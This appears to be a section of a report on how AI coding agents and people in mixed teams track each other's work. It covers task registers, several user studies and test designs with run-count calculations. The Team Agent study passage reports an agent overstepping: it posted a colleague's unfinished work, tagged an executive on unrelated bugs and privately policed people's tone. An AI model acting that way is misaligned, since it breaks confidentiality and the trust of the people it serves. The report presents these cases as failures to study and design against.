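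Zhan and colleagues did not run the same team without the board or with longer notes, so nobody knows how much the board contributed to the scores. But their experiment shows that more than a thousand agents can work on one program without tracking each other individually.

### Choosing whom agent A tracks

With only B to track, A has room for full records, which would take 2,000 tokens on the assumptions above. Suppose 98 more agents join the program. *MonoScale* (2026) tests a system that assigns tasks to agents from a pool of up to ten, and predicts that context length will become the main obstacle with hundreds or thousands. It suggests first retrieving a small set of relevant agents. A's harness can likewise select the agents relevant to A by comparing which code each agent reads and changes, which uses none of A's tokens.

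| Part | Entry for agent A |
|---|---|
| Question | Which agents are changing code that A uses, or using code that A is changing? |
| Source | A register where each agent's harness records the functions that the agent changes or calls. |
| Update rule | A's harness compares the register with A's own functions whenever an agent joins, saves a change or starts calling a new function. It notifies A only if the answer changes. |
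| Decision | A keeps full records of the agents on this list and none of the others. |
| Test | A tester runs 98 agents on unrelated code, then has one of them start calling `list_customers` halfway through. A fails if it changes the function's arguments without telling that agent, or if it contacts any of the other 97. |

A notice should interrupt agent A only if waiting until A's next scheduled check would waste work. If agent B changes the arguments of `list_customers` while A is writing ten calls to it, the harness should notify A before A writes the next one. If B corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, A can see the correction the next time it reads the file.

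## What changes when the teammates are people, agents or both

Suppose Priya, agent A's developer, opens the sorting program while A is working on it and replaces `key=str.lower` with `key=str.casefold`, which also ignores case but handles letters such as the German "ß" better. A's harness shows A that the line has changed. A might take the change for a mistake and undo it, accept it for this line only, or make the same change everywhere the program compares names. If agent B had made the edit, A could look up the description of B's request, but Priya has left no description, and she may not want A to keep a log of everything she does.

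### Five differences between people and agents

According to *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), earlier research offers no common framework for comparing human coworkers with AI. The table compares them on five points that matter for awareness, and its last column is inference.

| Point | A person | An AI agent | Effect on the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Notices things continuously while working | Receives a snapshot at each step | Alters the update rules, which must say when the agent looks |
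| Memory | Lasts from job to job, but fades and leaves with the person | Ends with the session unless the harness saves it | Adds an entry on whether a saved goal still holds |
| Identity | One person with one history | Often one of many copies of a model | Alters the identity entry, which must name the copy, its version and its tools |
| Access to others' work | Mostly glimpses | Complete logs, if the harness provides them | Removes some guesswork, but adds an entry on what the agent may pass on |
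| Casual contact | Builds friendship and trust as well as informing | Only informs | Removes company as a reason for an entry |

The unread messages in ParallACT and the gains with AgentRadio support the point about attention. A snapshot also leaves out whatever happens between two steps. If Priya tries a setting and removes it before A's next step, A won't learn that the setting doesn't work, though a colleague sitting beside her would.

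Saved records only partly make up for an agent's short memory. If a team drops a feature in a meeting but doesn't update the written plan, a developer who was there will probably remember the decision next week, while a new agent session will have only the outdated plan.

The commentary *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the identity problem. Developers can update an agent's model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools, and changes to its memory can affect which facts it retrieves. The "same" agent may then behave differently from one day to the next, sometimes without its users knowing. Copies of one model can have different tools, as Doug and Mira did, but they may share weaknesses. If a second copy of A's model approves A's code, it may have missed the same error A did.

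Complete logs don't guarantee understanding, as the overwriting in ParallACT showed. When teammates are people, logs may also let A read something that Priya hasn't finished or doesn't want to share.

The evidence on casual contact comes only from studies of people, such as the users of Portholes. The people on a mixed team still need this contact, and an agent that reads their chat may change what they are willing to write there.

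### When a person and an agent edit the same canvas

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied professional web designers who shared a canvas with an agent. In the first of two studies, ten participants had an agent build web pages in Figma, a design program. The agent worked in visible steps, such as adding a single frame or button, so participants could tell early whether it had misunderstood them. One participant saw which direction the agent was taking and began collecting reference images for the next section.

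Participants also wanted to intervene while the agent was running. After each step, the agent compared the canvas with its earlier state. The comparison included participants' edits but not who had made them, so the agent sometimes misinterpreted those edits or undid them. Participants who experienced this stopped editing during the agent's runs.

For the second study, the researchers built CLEO, an agent that recorded its own actions separately from the person's and summarised what the person had done while it was idle. CLEO changed its plan only if an edit conflicted with the plan or suggested a new direction. Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks lasting 70 minutes in total. They later watched recordings of their work and explained their choices.

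The researchers analysed 255 turns, each a complete response by CLEO to one request. In 86 turns, participants edited or reused CLEO's work, or took over part of its task, while CLEO was still running. They stopped it in only 18. The table lists what they did in those 86 turns, with responses based on Son and colleagues' proposals.

| What the participant did | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
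| Edited the element the agent was working on | Keep the edit and continue from there |
| Changed one element as an example | Make the same change to similar elements |
| Finished a task the agent hadn't started | Remove the task from its plan |
| Copied part of the agent's unfinished work | Leave that part as it is and carry on |
| Duplicated the whole draft to develop it separately | Continue with the original and leave the copy alone |

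An agent needs to know who made an edit, what they changed and how far they meant the change to apply. Software can record who edited what, but the intended scope is harder to determine. If someone turns one button blue, they may want only that button changed, or they may want all the others to match.

CLEO also had a stop button and accepted spoken instructions while it worked, so its separate records may not fully explain why participants were more willing to step in. The researchers did not test the two agents side by side.

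They suggest that an agent could watch for a cursor moving towards its work and pause before the person intervenes. But participants watched CLEO for many reasons, including to learn what it could do. Several wanted a more direct control that would let them drag the agent's on-screen character towards an element to ask for help there, or away from it to be left alone. With a control like this, A could learn what Priya wants without tracking her cursor.

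### Talking to an AI that follows the work

*An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people talk to an AI that knows what they are doing. Twenty designers each developed ideas for an electric scooter and a pair of headphones. The experiment used the Wizard of Oz method, in which people secretly do part of the work of a system that appears automatic.

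For one product, an experimenter looked at a camera image and the participant's canvas every 60 to 90 seconds to check what the participant was doing. The experimenter's description and a picture of the canvas then went to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. For the other product, the model received only the current step and requirement.

When the AI had the extra information, participants spoke to it more often (an average of 26.9 times, compared with 21.0) and more briefly (10.1 seconds at a time, compared with 13.9). One explained, "At least I don't have to remember what I did not tell it." Without the information, the AI sometimes moved on to the next requirement while the participant was still thinking about the previous one.

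More conversation isn't always better, as one participant spent many turns arguing with the AI. The researchers measured the conversation but not the quality of the designs. They also excluded six participants from these figures, three for not following the steps and three for typing too much instead of speaking. The other 14 knew which version they were using, so their expectations may have affected how they spoke.

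The better-informed AI also made mistakes about people. Like Cramton's students, it sometimes misread silence. It would assume that a quiet participant was stuck and interrupt their thinking.

Most participants also wanted awareness of the AI. They wanted to know when it would next act, where its statements came from, and whether it was available, was busy or had failed. These wishes resemble three requirements that *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* takes from earlier research: people must be able to observe what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

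### An agent in the team chat

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent called Team Agent at a large technology company, where more than 20 teams gave it access to their chats, documents and bug reports over five months. It answered questions, but it also acted without being asked, for example by filing bug reports, scheduling meetings and commenting on how people spoke to each other.

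The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026. They chose people with good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Some of the people who developed Team Agent co-wrote the paper, but they did not conduct or analyse the interviews.

The agent had plenty of information, yet it made mistakes in all four kinds of awareness from CSCW. It treated every file in the shared workspace as current, so it quoted old notes as fact and flagged differences between successive versions of a document as errors. One morning, developers on one team stopped work to deal with many of these comments. The agent also misjudged group structure when it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs that other people should have handled.

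The agent's social mistakes included taking a sarcastic joke seriously and offering to arrange a meeting for people who were happily debating in the chat. When one participant asked for help, the agent's response led colleagues to assume that someone was dealing with the request, but nobody else had responded and the agent wasn't helping. A designer should make an agent's acknowledgement look different from a person's promise to take on a problem.

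Team Agent also helped when an engineer's design document got lost in the chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a document of that kind, and the agent found it.

But having access to a file doesn't give an agent permission to share it. Another participant had told colleagues that a poster was going well, and the agent then posted a link to the unfinished poster, which the participant had left in the team's folder.

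Several participants felt watched. After the agent privately criticised people's tone, one participant felt a "need to be super positive all the time". Another thought their team was using the chat less. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as ones about hiring, to places the agent couldn't read. Mukhopadhyay and Luther (2026) note that psychological safety, or people's confidence that they can speak up without being punished, is often more fragile in mixed teams than in all-human ones.

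### How shared goals go out of date

A mixed team can also lose its shared understanding gradually, without anyone making an obvious mistake. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*. They interviewed four members of a scientific team and seven members of a machine-learning team, and used their own records and reflections to study their research team at Microsoft.

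The paper describes a cycle in which people agree on what they are doing, act on it, come to understand it differently and then have to rebuild their shared understanding. Members of the machine-learning team believed they were pursuing the same objective, but they had slightly different ideas of its priorities and of what would count as success. They often didn't notice these differences until the next meeting. Agents made the differences larger by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

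In the Microsoft team, agents looked first at the written goals, which often weren't updated when people's thinking changed. The agents could have found the newer thinking in the team's meeting transcripts, but there were 186 to search.

The teams repaired their understanding mainly by talking. The scientific team had its agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before it began an analysis. Members discussed the answers, and once three people gave three different answers to the same question. But much of this discussion never reached the agent's records, so someone who took over the work later might receive the code without the reasons behind it.

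Lindley and colleagues recommend rebuilding agreement at "consequential moments", when an action depends on a possibly outdated record and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. For example, Agent A should check with Priya before it changes how every list in her company's software is sorted, but it doesn't need to check before naming a variable.

The researchers have not yet tested this approach. They cite an experiment in which giving agents files of background information raised costs without generally improving success. Marking which records still apply may therefore be more useful than saving more of them.

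### Watching the work or watching the person

An agent that can watch its human colleagues can avoid undoing their edits and needs less explanation from them. People also seem to like the idea. In a survey reported in *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams*, features that supported situation awareness and the team's memory had the strongest effect on respondents' attitudes. But the respondents were judging descriptions of imaginary teams, with no AI actually watching them.

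The main objection to monitoring teammates is that it changes how people behave and can turn into supervision. This happened in two of the TeamSCOPE teams, and an agent could keep far more detailed logs than those teams had. An agent that comments on what it observes acts even more like a manager. *AI is a friend, a teammate, not a supervisor* (Weng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) examines how people perceive monitoring by AI teammates. Some of Team Agent's users also distinguished between a teammate and a supervisor, and one said that giving feedback "is a manager thing" and should never be an agent's job.

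People may mind an agent's attention more when it is directed at them than at a colleague. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants read about an AI that often acted on its own initiative. They felt worse about it when they imagined being the team lead who worked with it than when they imagined being one of the lead's peers. In the lead's position, they called it "bossy" and "constantly interrupting". A manager who watches an agent work with someone else could therefore underestimate how unwelcome it is to that person.

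However, one manager who used Team Agent would have welcomed criticism from it if no colleague dared to speak up. These differing preferences are a good reason to let each person decide whether to receive such comments, rather than switch them on for a whole team.

An agent can often watch the work without watching the person. Cheng and colleagues gave their AI information from both a camera and the canvas, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the camera was needed. In *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a group of agents followed changes to a document and started discussions about them. Twenty participants each planned events with DocuTeam and with an ordinary side-panel chat. With DocuTeam, they sent 46% fewer messages to steer the discussion and made 39% more changes to the document. Independent judges rated the DocuTeam plans as more novel, relevant and specific, and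 participants' mental effort did not rise significantly. The two systems differed in several ways, but DocuTeam achieved these results by monitoring the document.

Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent collected much the same data as the company's e-mail and chat systems. They think people worried more about surveillance by the agent because it took part in conversations and presented itself as a peer. A quieter agent might attract fewer complaints, but people who haven't noticed that an agent is monitoring them haven't consented to it.

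Team Agent had safeguards. Every member signed a consent form, and teams could limit whom the agent messaged privately. Adding "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug report stopped the agent from reading it. Even so, one participant didn't remember anyone agreeing to private messages, and another felt the agent had been "thrust upon us". The tag also protects only people who remember to use it. In a channel where people mainly socialise, it would be safer for the agent to read only messages addressed to it by default.

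Some participants found Team Agent less helpful because its developers kept its private conversations out of its group chats. One pointed out that a good project manager can act on something said in private without revealing it. This takes judgement, and another participant said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information they should share widely. Until an agent can make that judgement reliably, it should use what it learns only in the place where it learned it, unless the person concerned agrees otherwise.

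### What agent A may record about Priya

An entry about a person needs a sixth part that states who can see the information and how long the harness keeps it. The designer should also collect less about Priya than about agent B.

| Kind of awareness | About agent B | About Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | Whether B is running, waiting or finished | Whether she is taking questions, as she has set it herself, with no record of her idle time |
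| Social | Messages read, proposals accepted, promises made and kept | Her answers and promises about the work, with no guesses about her mood |
| Group-structural | B's tools, version, tasks and developer | Her role and what she may approve, with no rating of her ability |
| Workspace | B's edits, drafts and commands | Her edits to shared files, with nothing from her private drafts, screen or camera |

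Priya should be able to see everything A's harness records about her and correct mistakes. She shouldn't be able to erase an approval that other people are relying on, but she can withdraw it, and the record should then show both decisions. The harness should delete the rest of its records about her when the job ends. Her manager can read the program's edit history like anyone else on the project, but should not receive counts of her edits or a list of how quickly she answered A's questions.

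The mixed team then needs three new entries. Two are for A, and one is for Priya because she also has to keep track of A.

| Part | What did Priya mean by her edit? | Does the goal still hold? | What is A doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has Priya changed the sorting call, and does the change apply elsewhere? | Does Priya still want the list to ignore case? | What is A changing, what will it do next, and how can Priya stop it? |
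| Source | The file's history, with her account ID, and her answer if A asks. | The written requirement, with the date and the name of the person who last confirmed it. | A status display that A's harness produces from A's actions and current plan. |
| Update rule | A's harness checks after each of A's steps and labels her edits separately from A's. | A's harness checks before any action that is hard to undo, and when someone new takes over the project. | The harness updates the display at every step, and notifies Priya if A's model or tools change. |
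| Decision | A keeps her edit. If other code still uses `str.lower`, A asks her before changing it. | If a later decision conflicts with the requirement, A asks Priya which one applies. | Priya lets A continue, gives it a new instruction or stops it. |
| Test | A tester changes `str.lower` to `str.casefold` between two of A's steps. A fails if it undoes the change or copies it elsewhere without asking. | A tester adds meeting notes that drop the requirement but leaves the old goal in place. A fails if it carries on without asking. | A tester has A plan an edit to the wrong file. The display fails if Priya can't spot the plan and stop A in time. |
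| Who sees it, and for how long | Everyone with access to the program, for as long as the file's history lasts. | Everyone on the project, until a new requirement replaces it. | Priya and anyone else whose work A may change, until the job ends. |

The designer should also test A with an edit whose purpose is clear. If Priya adds the comment "use casefold everywhere", A should make the change throughout the program without asking her again.

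## Testing whether an agent has the awareness it needs

Suppose agent A's harness keeps every entry in the specification up to date, and A still overwrites B's change to the sorting call. The entry's own test will catch the overwrite, but it won't show whether A missed the change or saw it and carried on. Nor will it show which entries A could do without. Three further tests can help:

1. In a question test, the tester stops A partway through the job, asks what its teammates are doing and compares the answers with the truth.
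2. In a removal test, the tester takes one entry away and measures the change in joint success.
3. In a change test, the tester alters a teammate's state in the middle of the job and watches whether A's behaviour follows.

### Stopping the work to ask

The question test has a precedent in aviation research. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) examined a way to measure what people know while they are busy. For example, the researcher freezes a simulated flight, asks the pilot where the other aircraft are, and checks the answers against the simulator. In two studies, Endsley found that the interruptions did not disturb people's normal behaviour and that memory limits did not spoil the answers.

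The summary *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains why researchers freeze the task to ask questions instead of waiting until it ends. People who answer afterwards forget things, reconstruct what they must have known and overgeneralise. The freezes come at random moments so that nobody can prepare for them. The questions are about facts, because a pilot who has missed an aircraft altogether may still feel well informed.

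Gonzalez and colleagues considered the method for a computer model of a human operator, so the idea of applying it to software isn't new. An agent is also easier to freeze than a pilot. A harness can stop A between any two steps, copy its context window, ask the copy the questions and then delete it. The original A never sees the questions, so one such as "Has B changed the function's arguments?" can't remind it to check.

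A tester who controls B knows the true answers without relying on the records that A's harness uses. The table gives a question for each kind of awareness.

| Kind | Question for A | Truth when the tester stops A | Answer based on an old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Is B running? | B finished two minutes ago | Yes |
| Social | What does B still owe A? | Nothing, because B has withdrawn its promise | The combined line |
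| Group-structural | Who owns the sorting call? | Nobody, because B's claim has expired | B |
| Workspace | Which arguments does `list_customers` take in B's copy? | `names` and `descending` | Only `names` |

The tester should ask the copy once with A's tools switched off, to see what A knows at that moment, and once with them on, to see whether A can find the answer. A doesn't need to remember who owns the sorting call if it always checks the register before an edit. But if A is writing ten calls to `list_customers`, it should already know the function's arguments.

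An agent can score well without tracking anything. If B is running at 90% of the freezes, an agent that always answers "running" will score 90%, so the tester should change B's state often. Counting "I don't know" separately from wrong answers also helps, because an agent that knows it lacks a fact can look it up, whereas one with a false belief will probably act on it.

### CollabSim: questions after every action

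*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) questions agents throughout four group tasks that researchers originally designed for people.

- **Shape Factory.** Each agent can make one shape cheaply but receives orders only for other shapes, so it has to trade or pay more to make them itself.
- **DayTrader.** In each round, agents can invest privately and double their money, or pay into a pool that triples and pays out equally to everyone.
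- **Hidden Profile.** Three agents choose a job candidate. Each has only some of the facts, and the facts they all share favour the wrong person.
- **Map Task.** A guide can see a route on a map and has to describe it to a follower, who sees only the landmarks and draws the route.

The researchers ran the tasks with Llama-4, Qwen3.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After every action, the agent had to say how it saw the situation, what it thought the others were trying to do, and what it planned to do.

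This resembles Endsley's method, but the scoring doesn't compare the agents' answers with the truth. Chen and colleagues recorded how confident each agent said it was about the team's shared understanding. They also measured how similar the agents' answers were, using a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

The Map Task shows that confidence reveals little. The next table gives the results for agents with ordinary instructions, first when the guide could not see the follower's drawing and then when it could. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

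| Model | Accuracy, drawing hidden | Confidence, drawing hidden | Accuracy, drawing visible | Confidence, drawing visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Llama-4 drew the worst routes but was the most confident, so a designer who relied on these confidence scores would have picked the wrong model. GPT-5.5's accuracy nearly doubled while its confidence barely changed, and Qwen3.6 became more confident as its accuracy fell by more than half. The scores measure confidence in a shared understanding, which isn't quite a forecast of accuracy, since a follower might understand the guide and still draw badly.

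Agents can score well on this measure by giving similar wrong answers, as those that accepted o3's invented contact list would have. Correct answers can also differ. When asked what their partner is trying to do, the guide should answer "draw the route" and the follower "describe the route". Chen and colleagues found that, in all four tasks, answers about partners' intentions were less alike than answers about the situation, and concluded that agents struggle to align on intentions. Part of that difference may come from agents having different partners and different jobs.

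In DayTrader, answers became more alike as the group grew. Judging from the logs, this was probably because agents converged on private investment, which left the group with less money than the shared pool would have.

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) comes closer to a real check. It had three models and pairs of people describe team members' beliefs, commitments and goals from recorded dialogues, then compared these descriptions with those of people who had also watched the video. But the models were describing a team they didn't work in. Combining this comparison with CollabSim's live questions would give a designer something much like Endsley's test.

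### What changed when agents could see, say or read more

CollabSim also varied how much agents could see of each other. The detailed settings and results show that the "visibility" condition gave agents more information than the baseline. Guides in the baseline only heard from the follower, while those in the visibility condition could also see the drawing. In Shape Factory, the condition added a dashboard of teammates' money, production and orders. One passage in the paper conflicts with this by giving the baseline agents a live view of their teammates' progress, which would mean the visibility condition removed information.

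When the guide could see the drawing, accuracy rose in six of eight combinations of model and instructions. With the dashboard, agents accepted a larger share of proposed trades in seven of eight combinations, but their average wealth rose in only two. Perhaps this is because the guide could use what it saw to correct its next instruction, while knowing a teammate's bank balance didn't lower the cost of anyone's shapes.

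Limits on messages had less consistent effects. Chen and colleagues report that cooperation in DayTrader fell for all four models, but with ordinary instructions, Qwen3.6 and Claude didn't cooperate even without the limits. With extra instructions about collaboration, Qwen3.6's cooperation rose from 56.8% to 83.1% when messages were limited.

Those extra instructions summarised several theories and told agents to confirm what both sides had understood, state their view of the task, keep track of who knows what, and say neither too much nor too little. In the basic version of DayTrader, cooperation rose for every model, from 0% to 83.1% for Claude but only from 3.5% to 3.7% for GPT-5.5. But in groups of six, Llama-4's cooperation fell from 63.7% to 15.4%. In Hidden Profile with messages of at most 15 words, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6. Some agents apparently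 treated the theories as advice on politeness and agreed before anyone had shared the facts that only one of them knew.

The gap between what agents said and what they did was wider in larger groups. When DayTrader grew from three agents to nine, agents with the extra instructions cooperated less, whichever of the four models they ran on. Yet their stated confidence rose with three of the models and stayed the same with Llama-4. The agents were also instructed to maximise their own money, so they may have been aware of what their teammates needed and still decided not to help.

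All these numbers need caution because the paper doesn't state how many sessions each result covers, and the percentages could each come from a single session. In Hidden Profile, a fall from 100% to 0% would then be a difference of three votes. The results are a good source of hypotheses about instructions, but a designer shouldn't choose a prompt based on them.

### Removing an entry

An agent can answer every question correctly without that knowledge improving its work. A removal test checks for this by running the same jobs with the full specification and then with one entry removed. If joint success stays the same, the entry may not be worth the tokens it uses.

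*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses a version of this design. It trains agents to work together in Minecraft, on the web and with shared tools, and compares the full method with two variants, one that keeps only beliefs about the partner's actions and one that keeps only beliefs about the task.

A test of whether awareness helps has to measure success from the work itself. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates software teams in which each agent has an "Alignment Factor" for how well it understands its task. The simulator raises this number after a useful message and multiplies the agent's working hours by it, so ten hours' work counts as three hours' progress at 0.3 and six at 0.6. Researchers can use the simulation to explore when a message would be worth the time it takes if better understanding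 sped up work in this way, but they can't use it to test whether understanding helps, because the simulator assumes that it does.

Removing one entry at a time can also hide the value of entries that overlap. In the household experiment with Gemini, removing either the view of the partner or the shared knowledge of objects added fewer than 300 steps to an episode, but removing both added 1,207. A designer who tested only single removals might have dropped both, expecting a much smaller slowdown. Entries that draw on the same source, such as B's saves, are good candidates for testing by removing them together.

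The tester must also make sure that A can't get the removed information another way. If A loses its entry on B's edits but B announces each edit in a message, A will do well without the entry, and the result will be little evidence of whether A needs to know about the edits.

### How many runs a removal test needs

Coding agents can behave differently each time, so a small difference between two sets of runs may be luck. Suppose the true rate of joint success is 16% without an entry and 26% with it, the rates Opus achieved in ParallACT when agents didn't know a peer existed and when they did.

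Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. For two separate sets of runs with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each set is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With 0.16 and 0.26, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.327 ÷ 0.01, or about 257 runs per set. A slightly stricter version gives 260, so the two sets need about 520 runs in total. With 50 runs in each, the power is only about 23%, so the trial would miss a real ten-point gain roughly three times in four.

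A paired design, in which the tester runs the same tasks with and without the entry, can do better. The tester ignores tasks that end the same way both times, then compares how many succeeded only with the entry with how many succeeded only without it. This removes much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. How much it helps depends on how often the two runs of a task end differently.

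| What the entry does | Tasks whose result changes | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues 10% of tasks and breaks none | 10% | 77 |
| Rescues 15% and breaks 5% | 20% | 155 |
| Results with and without it are unrelated | 34% | 262 |

Each task needs two runs, so the best case takes 154 runs in place of 520, and the worst case saves nothing.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* used a paired test. Opus passed eight of the 50 contradictory tasks unaware and 13 aware, but no pattern with a net gain of five could have been significant. Even in the most favorable case, where awareness turned five failures into passes and no passes into failures, chance alone would make all five changes go the same way 6.25% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. If awareness really does add ten percentage points, a test with 50 paired tasks would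 detect it at most 38% of the time.

The non-significant result doesn't show that awareness had no effect on Opus. The six open-weight set-ups are better evidence that awareness has little effect, because they averaged 19% both with and without it on 85 tasks each. Running the same 50 tasks five times would give a more precise result for those tasks, but not for the next 200 that a developer might assign.

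Agent A has 13 entries about B. Testing each entry by removing it takes 14 sets of runs: one with all the entries and 13 that each leave out a different entry. At 260 runs per set, that is 3,640 runs. Even if none of the entries mattered, 13 independent tests would have almost an even chance of producing at least one false positive.

The designer can start with fewer runs by testing jobs in which the entry should matter every time, such as those in the entries' own tests. If removing the entry cuts success on such a job from 80% to 30%, about 20 runs per condition are enough to detect the drop. This shows that the entry can help, but not how often it will help in ordinary work. Measuring that requires a larger trial on ordinary jobs, which the designer might reserve for the entries that use the most tokens.

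### Changing a teammate's state

A removal test may show that an entry makes no difference, but not why. A may not need the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Researchers have seen the second problem in tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. *EnactToM* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models tracked a character's beliefs correctly but didn't act on them.

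A change test looks at what A does. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) illustrates this with short scenarios about a container. The model knows what is inside, and its teammate has to answer a question about the contents. In some scenarios the teammate was out of the room when the contents were switched, and in others it already knows what is inside. The model should speak up only in the first case.

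The best models did this almost perfectly when they could reason before answering. Across models, reasoning helped most by stopping them from telling people things unnecessarily. A change test therefore needs to include cases where nothing relevant has changed, as the entries' own tests do. A coding job is also harder than a short scenario, because A may have to notice one relevant change among hundreds of lines while busy with something else.

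For the sorting job, the tester can copy the whole workspace, including both agents, just after B has promised to save the combined line. B then carries on in one copy and withdraws its promise in the other. A should leave the call alone in the first copy and write the line itself in the second. The two copies share the same past, so a consistent difference in A's behaviour must come from the withdrawal. A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so the tester should run each copy several times. A third copy, in which B only corrects the spelling of a comment, would show whether A overreacts.

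The tester should also count the steps between the change and A's response. If A discovers the withdrawal only after 20 steps, it may still pass the test, but the designer could save those steps by adding a notice.

Asking questions in the same runs helps to locate a fault.

| A's answer about B | A's behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The entry works |
| Right | Wrong | A has the information but doesn't use it, so more frequent updates won't help |
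| Wrong | Right | A was lucky, or the harness protected it, for example by rejecting an outdated save |
| Wrong | Wrong | The information is missing or out of date, or A has misread it |

A wrong answer with the right behaviour is easy to overlook because the job succeeds. If the harness prevented the mistake, A may not need the knowledge. If A was lucky, the fault will return in another job.

### Failures that awareness would not prevent

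These tests can check the entries a designer has written. To find out what the four kinds of awareness leave out, the designer can compare them with a list of ways agent teams fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 14 "failure modes" in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, after six expert annotators had studied seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks.

The last column of the table lists the kind of awareness, if any, that would have prevented each failure mode. This sorting is the report author's own, based on Cemri and colleagues' definitions of the modes.

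| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Awareness that would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | None |
| Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another agent's job | Group-structural |
| Step repetition | Agents redo finished work | Workspace |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier point | None |
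| Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | None |
| Conversation reset | A discussion starts again for no good reason | None |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when a request is unclear | Social |
| Task derailment | Agents drift away from the goal | None |
| Information withholding | An agent keeps back something a teammate needs | Social |
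| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a teammate's advice | Social |
| Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent decides on one thing and does another | None |
| Premature termination | Agents stop before the work is complete | Workspace |
| Missing or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | None |
| Incorrect verification | Somebody checks the result and misses the error | None |

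Six of the failure modes match a kind of awareness: three social, two workspace and one group-structural. The other eight, which match none, made up about two-thirds of the failures, according to Cemri and colleagues' figures.

Some of these decisions are debatable. An agent that repeats its own steps needs a better memory, not more knowledge of its teammates. A rule about when to stop might count as a group procedure, which would make it part of group-structural awareness. Depending on how these two modes are classified, between seven and nine modes have no matching kind of awareness. Matching "ignoring another agent's input" to a kind is also generous. The sender could notice that its advice was ignored and repeat it, but CooperBench shows that an agent may read a warning and still ignore it.

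No failure mode on the list requires informal awareness, probably because the systems in the study mostly ran under software that decided whose turn it was, so an agent rarely needed to check whether a teammate was still running. The models are also older than those in ParallACT. Cemri and colleagues don't present their list as complete, and it has no obvious place for overwriting a teammate's code or obeying somebody without authority.

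*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the list with failures among agents that serve different principals and keep their information private. It finds that loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Of the 11 failure modes that remain for a team like A and B, five fit a kind of awareness. The paper also adds modes that arise only when agents have separate principals, private information or a physical workspace, so a designer of such a team should consult both lists.

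The failure modes that match no kind of awareness mostly concern an agent's own task, memory or checking, so adding entries about B won't fix them. If A checks only that the sorting program runs without an error, and not where "Zoe" comes in the list, it can have a perfect record of B's edits and still deliver a program that puts capitals first.
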